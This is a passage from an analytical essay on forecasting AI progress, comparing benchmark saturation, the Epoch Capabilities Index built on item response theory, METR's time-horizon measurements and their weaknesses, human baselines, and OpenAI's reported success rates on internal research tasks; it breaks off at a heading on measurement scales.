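Only ARC-AGI-3 has enough scores to show a trend, and one simple forecast based on it did well. In July 2026 the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extended the trend line and expected the test to be saturated by the end of the year. By December the best model had scored 81.2% in the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter. But this forecast was about a set of games. The foundation describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and it replaces each test once machines catch up. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas. Scores will presumably start low again, and how fast they rose on the old games gives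 little indication of how fast they will rise on the new tasks.

A straight line through the AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100% in early 2029, but three of the abilities being scored (storing memories, retrieving them and speed) didn't improve at all between the two models. If these three stayed where they were and all the others reached full marks, the total would be 77%. One good method for storing memories could change that within a year, but the two sets of scores don't show when one will be found. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so an employer could replace many workers with a system well short of 100%, or find that a system with full marks lacks the specialised knowledge for the job.

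## Can many benchmarks be combined into one number?

Measuring a long trend requires a benchmark that lasts, but benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted less than a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By late November the best score was 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*.

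Very hard tests have the opposite problem. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. A benchmark can therefore compare only models that score in the middle of its range, and models pass through that range quickly. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to connect several benchmarks.

### How overlapping tests share a scale

Schools face a similar problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

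expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. WeirdML will be useful for longer, but it separates similar models less sharply.

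Suppose an old model takes an easy test and a hard one, while a new model takes only the hard one. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

1. The old model scores 73% on the easy test. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1.
2. The old model scores 27% on the hard test. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, the test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 2.
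3. The new model scores 88% on the hard test. Since σ(2) = 0.88, its capability is two units above the difficulty, at 4.

The new model never took the easy test, but the formula predicts it would score 98%. The old model's two scores connect the tests. Without that connection, nobody could tell whether 88% on one test is better than 73% on the other.

The gap between the models also depends on the slope. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 1.5 and the new model's capability 2.5, so the gap would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. Estimating the slopes requires scores from many more models.

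Real models' scores on three mathematics benchmarks, published by Epoch AI, show the same linking. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder problems.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
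| o1-mini (September 2024) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but GPT-4 and o1-mini connect them.

The S-curve also makes a nearly saturated benchmark a poor measure of capability. At 95% the curve is only about a fifth as steep as at 50%, so the same noise in the score causes about five times the uncertainty in capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would place a model on the index to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it only to within 4. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so an error of 4 points equals more than three months of progress.

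### The Rosetta Stone paper

Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

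The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This rate is fairly robust. When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen sets of benchmarks, the median was 0.54. They also checked whether developers had inflated the results by training for particular tests. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. That is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance.

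The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is less certain. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the authors think the method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues related the scale to METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete). They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the others:

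time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Among single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. The yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is equivalent to doubling it about every four months.

Extending the trend for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published 17 weeks is closer to 11 than to 48, so it probably counts every hour of the week. An error of only 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%, and the conversion extrapolates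 far beyond the few hours that models could manage in 2025.

### Detecting an acceleration

A straight line will be wrong if AI starts to speed up its own development. To test how soon their method would detect this, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability began to grow twice as fast in 2027. They generated benchmark scores for these models, estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with a single bend. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months.

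The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On the real data, the method estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2.

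### The public index

Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. The forecast of 4.4 for October 2028 is roughly 192 on the ECI scale.

Epoch AI has also replaced the paper's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The two reference models' scores have no uncertainty because they define the scale. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for factors such as guessing.

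The table lists the models that set records from late 2025 to the summer of 2026, from data that Epoch AI used in September.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
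| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals for the last two overlap almost completely, so it isn't clear which model was better. By late November the top score had reached 173, among 242 models. Epoch AI's trend line, which rises 14 points a year, gives between 168 and 169 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. The best model was therefore about four months ahead of the trend, but within the prediction interval.

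Scores can also move when a model hasn't changed, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in the September data and 152 in November. A two-point shift equals almost two months of progress, so a forecaster should use scores from a single edition of the index.

### Whether one number is enough

The index assumes that each model has one general capability, and the benchmarks agree surprisingly well. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

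A single number does not capture all the differences between developers. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with the predicted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a measure of general capability should. The second was only borderline significant. It was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest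 on it were all versions of Claude.

The strong first dimension has two explanations. The "deep" one is that a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. The "contingent" one is that improving one ability does not improve the others, but customers want them all, so developers work on all of them at once. Newer models would then beat older ones on most tests, and scores on different benchmarks would be correlated. The second dimension is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

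The explanation matters for forecasting. If a single ability drives all the scores, a rising index suggests that models are also improving at work that no benchmark covers. If developers have to train each skill separately, the index shows progress only on the skills they have chosen to train, and models could remain unable to do jobs that need other skills even as the index rises.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, and this collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. The method uses each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

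### Placing people on the scale

To give a date when machines will match people, the index also needs a human level. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said that the index had no human baseline and no score that represented AGI. The obvious solution is to treat each group of people as another model and enter its benchmark results. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this on a scale like the paper's, where GPT-5 scored 2.81.

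| Group | Capability | Trend in the best models reaches it | Human scores used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | 2 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | – | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 | 2 |

The forecast for top performers has a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but the interval does not account for error in the human level. That level is based on one leading GeoBench player and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the human groups has enough benchmark scores to meet Epoch AI's requirement for including a model. Only the skilled generalists have four scores, and one of those, 97% on GSM8K, is too high to count.

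The Lab had to remove eight benchmarks that are easy for people but were hard for AI, such as ARC-AGI, to get a sensible order. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the method rates as difficult because AI models struggled with them. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, which the average humans were not given and would have done badly on.

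A commenter objected that people in these groups are clearly still employable, even though models had supposedly overtaken most of them. The Lab replied that its results cover only well-defined technical problems under controlled conditions. That is a fair defence of the measurements, but it means they don't show that AI matched experts at their jobs in May 2025.

An August 2026 version of the index replaces the single capability with four. Each benchmark has a separate weight for each capability, and a strong capability can make up for a weak one. The capabilities' names come from the benchmarks that depend on them most.

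| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans; trend reaches domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists; trend passes expert committees by mid-2027 |
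| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody tested the leading models |

This version predicts missing scores much better than a single scale, and it can represent a person who finds puzzles easy and chemistry exams impossible. The result for science probably reflects memory more than research ability. Skilled people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a model that remembers facts from every field has a large advantage.

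The four abilities are hard to estimate because only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six for each model or group of people. At first, repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities. The developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new version of a model will probably improve on the last, which is an awkward assumption in a model used to forecast progress. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average humans in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human group in agentic work.

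More human data would help most. The same groups of people would have to take both easy and hard benchmarks for each ability, so that their scores connect the benchmarks as GPT-4's and o1-mini's scores connect the mathematics tests. A complete table for the Lab's five groups and 31 remaining benchmarks would have 155 scores, but the Lab found only 12. The benchmark's creators estimated one of those, the experts' 90% on the broad exam MMLU, rather than measuring it.

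## Can AI be measured by the human work it can do?

The Epoch index lacks a reliable human level. METR's time horizons include a human comparison because they are measured in human working time. "Two hours" means more to most people than "150 on the index", which is probably why METR's chart has become popular with forecasters.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three sets:

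- 66 single steps take a person between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password.
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST take between a minute and 30 hours. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another.
- Seven machine-learning research problems, from a set called RE-Bench, count as eight hours each.

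The measurement then has four steps.

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks METR's researchers estimated the length instead.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task about eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
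3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results: probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)). Here t is the task's length in human time, σ is the same function as in Epoch AI's index, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

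This is close to the item response theory behind the Epoch index, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, not by which models fail the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking it to try again would therefore help only with the last group.

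In the 2025 results, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

In January METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one, and every 89 days since 2024. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though most of the models were the same.

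### The readings in 2026

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
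| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention because its 50% horizon of 12 hours was well above the trend. The newsletter Understanding AI, which gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end is so uncertain because a horizon is hard to estimate precisely without many tasks both above and below it, and few of METR's tasks were too hard for Opus 4.6. The ranking of models also depends on the success rate used. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon.

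METR now warns that readings above 16 hours on this suite, including the one for Mythos Preview, are unreliable. Much stronger models have come out since then.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but someone has to time people doing them. In January, METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour. At those rates, three successful attempts at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would cost $25,000 to $50,000, before bonuses and failed attempts, and a suite needs dozens of such tasks.

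METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

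These open-ended tasks are harder to measure because no program can mark them. An expert has to judge each answer, experts disagree, and it is no longer clear what counts as success. The tasks are also harder for developers to train models on, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore probably the ones on which models improve fastest.

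### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster chooses the horizon that counts as human parity, extends the trend to it, and adjusts for differences between the tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours. New employees typically start to be useful after about a month, and a system that could do month-long tasks might be able to learn the background a job requires. On the seven-month trend, they expected such a system in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. On the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, it could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026.

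The date applies only to software tasks. In 2025, Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that readers had taken the study to predict AGI within five years. Kwa and colleagues had already distinguished software tasks from AGI in a footnote.

No time horizon obviously marks parity with humans. When METR fitted its curve to its human testers, they had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, which the best models passed in 2025. METR considers this figure artificially low because many testers guessed or gave up early to move on to better-paid tasks. At the other extreme, a machine that could do everything at least as well as people would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below half of theirs. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to start growing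 faster than exponentially to get there.

*Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project's forecasters spread their probability over required time horizons that differ by several powers of ten, because large software projects occupy whole teams for years and nobody knows how long a test task must be before success on it implies success on such projects.

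The next table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. It starts from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026 and applies three doubling times that METR has measured: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

| Horizon that stands for parity | Doublings needed | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.3 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 | Early 2027 |
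| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.8 | Late 2029 | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |
| Ten working years | 10.2 | Late 2031 | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |
| A hundred working years | 13.5 | Mid-2033 | Early 2031 | Mid-2029 |

Even raising the threshold from a month of human work to a century delays the forecast date by only two and a half to five and a half years. The starting point is another source of error. Mythos Preview's interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about a year at the middle rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 11 months.

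All of these dates assume that the growth rate holds, and forecasters have already had to change their minds about it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had seen a reasonable case for even faster progress, with a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi remarks of the latest revisions that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically.

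### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are unusually neat. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions, and is marked by a program. Kwa and colleagues list other differences from real work: no other agents to work with or compete against, few limits on resources, few penalties for a single mistake, and an environment that changes only when the agent acts. They scored the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on the messier ones.

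Witkin thinks those results should have been the headline finding. No model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR replies that success rose at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. If so, messiness delays a given level of performance but doesn't stop progress towards it. That answer is reasonable for this suite, but even the messier tasks had to be neat enough for a program to mark. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

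Research is messier still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how a team led from Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who had written the original papers unambiguously rejected the agents' work. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after testing them on poor or made-up data, and both finished with more than half of one budget unspent. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a test with an automatic marker would rarely reveal failures of this kind.

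Models may also have memorised some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have solutions on the internet. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of these, eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions and another ten of tasks that were public without solutions. METR also tested three models on a handful of problems from its own private code, where the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The results were consistent with the curve, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small.

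A developer could also raise its score by training for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only six tasks took between two and four hours, and most of them came from cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests could therefore lengthen a model's horizon without making it better at other long tasks.

### Few human testers

METR's human times come from a small group. Witkin counts 140 engineers, recruited mainly through METR staff's professional contacts, and about three successful attempts per task. The engineers were paid by the hour, so slow work paid more, but they also earned bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest. METR says the scheme instead encouraged people to guess or give up. The times also leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The opposing incentives make it hard to tell whether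 the times are too long or too short.

METR's main defence is that getting every human time wrong by the same factor wouldn't change the doubling time. If the human times were all ten times too long, the horizons would be too, and AI would reach any threshold 3.3 doublings later, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

The defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If the times were right for tasks of a few seconds but ten times too long for tasks of an hour or two, the growth from GPT-2 to o3 would shrink from 11.7 doublings to 8.4, and the doubling time would rise from about seven months to nine and a half. Such an error is possible because METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks with special software, while outside contractors timed the longer ones. However, when Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend for 2023 to 2025 without the shortest tasks, it was about 20%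 faster than the long-run trend.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. They estimated the relation from the data instead of assuming a straight line. Human time worked well overall, but between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so growth in an AI's time horizon within that range reflects less improvement than it appears to. This may be because people spent much of the time on things other than the task itself. In METR's recordings of tasks of five to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

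### Half the time, and only in software

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with current AI. Mythos Preview still had plenty of room to improve at a success rate of 80% or 95%, although people had claimed that it "broke" METR's chart by solving nearly everything in the suite.

METR answers that the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would make the result unreliable. If Mythos Preview's fitted curve held up to a 99% success rate, however, its 99% horizon would be only about three and a half minutes.

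A different assumption gives a longer horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, which would make its success rate fall exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. Mythos Preview's 99% horizon would be 15 minutes, and every model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured 50% horizons are about four to ten times as long as the 80% horizons, rather than three, so a constant chance of failure doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Nobody yet has a good measurement for work that must be right almost every time.

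Marcus also stresses that the chart covers only software. Mythos Preview may manage many 16-hour programming tasks, but that doesn't mean it can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR agrees. In follow-up work it found exponential trends in other fields too, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. A single time horizon for AI as a whole is therefore not meaningful, and a forecast for lawyers or nurses should be based on tasks from their own work.

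### Success on real research at OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken, and it excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

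OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

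OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The bias could go in either direction. People learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those, but they also delegate more difficult jobs as the agents improve.

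In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear requests and broken tools. For Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, he gets about nine minutes. To estimate what METR's suite would have shown, he converts scores on the Epoch index, using the rule that five points double the 80% horizon. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their real-work horizons.

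### Whose hours?

METR's hours may not be comparable to OpenAI's. METR times contractors who have never seen the project, while researchers at OpenAI work on code they know well. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference by giving real problems from METR's code to contractors and to the code's maintainers. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success fitted the curve when task length was based on the contractors' time, but was worse than the curve predicted when it was based on the maintainers' time.

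If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced insider, they must be multiplied by five to 18 to be comparable with METR's. Naam's gap of 33 then shrinks to between about two and seven, and the gap of 41 for Google to between about two and eight. Naam knows about this effect but takes tenfold as its upper limit, which leaves a gap of three or four. The range of five to 18 comes from just five problems, and OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take. The right correction might therefore be smaller, and my reading would be too generous to METR if the estimating agent based its estimate on a newcomer. It seems more likely that most of the gap comes from the difference between an insider's time and a newcomer's, and that the messiness of real work accounts for the rest.

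The growth rates are easier to compare, because a constant difference in units cancels out. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's four published figures with each range placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these rough horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

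The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 131 days on METR's suite. The 80% horizon hardly grew, whereas on METR's suite the two have risen together. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to, but they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In real work, agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

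A difference in the rate of improvement is a more serious problem for forecasters than a gap in current performance. Naam concedes that steady doubling every 131 days would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, or two and a half years. But if reliability in real work improves much more slowly than the benchmark trend, the delay keeps growing.

### Paid work and its cost

Other measures test AI on work that somebody would pay for. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the launch, they judged the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better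 than the expert's in just under half of cases. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in about 71% of cases.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, for which clients had paid more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

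The two results are compatible because the tasks and the scoring differ. GDPval tasks come with background material and require one document or file, while the freelance projects often require several kinds of software and a finished product with no serious faults. A model can win half of its GDPval comparisons even if some of its losing entries are unusable, but an unusable product earns no credit on the Remote Labor Index. Both launch results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

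Neither score includes what the AI costs to run, but METR's expenditure horizon does. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The Decoder describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a model estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Contestants spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

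The six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made small ones. The agents started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

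A horizon in dollars avoids some of the problems with a horizon in hours. It needs no pass mark, and it includes the computing used in experiments, which can cost far more than the researcher's time. But it also depends on prices, so if the cost of running a model halves and nothing else changes, the model's expenditure horizon rises even though the model is no more capable. That is useful for forecasting when companies will replace people, but a forecaster who wants to know when machines will match people would have to separate the trend in prices from the trend in capability.

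## Do equal steps on these scales mean equal gains in ability?

The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index rise in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, curve steeply upwards. The two measures mostly agree on which models are better, but progress looks steady on the first and explosive on the second. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure can settle which it is, because none has units that represent equal amounts of ability.

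### Orderings, intervals and ratios

The usual classification of scales goes back to a 1946 paper by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. The table gives the relevant parts, with the changes to the numbers that each scale allows, as set out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

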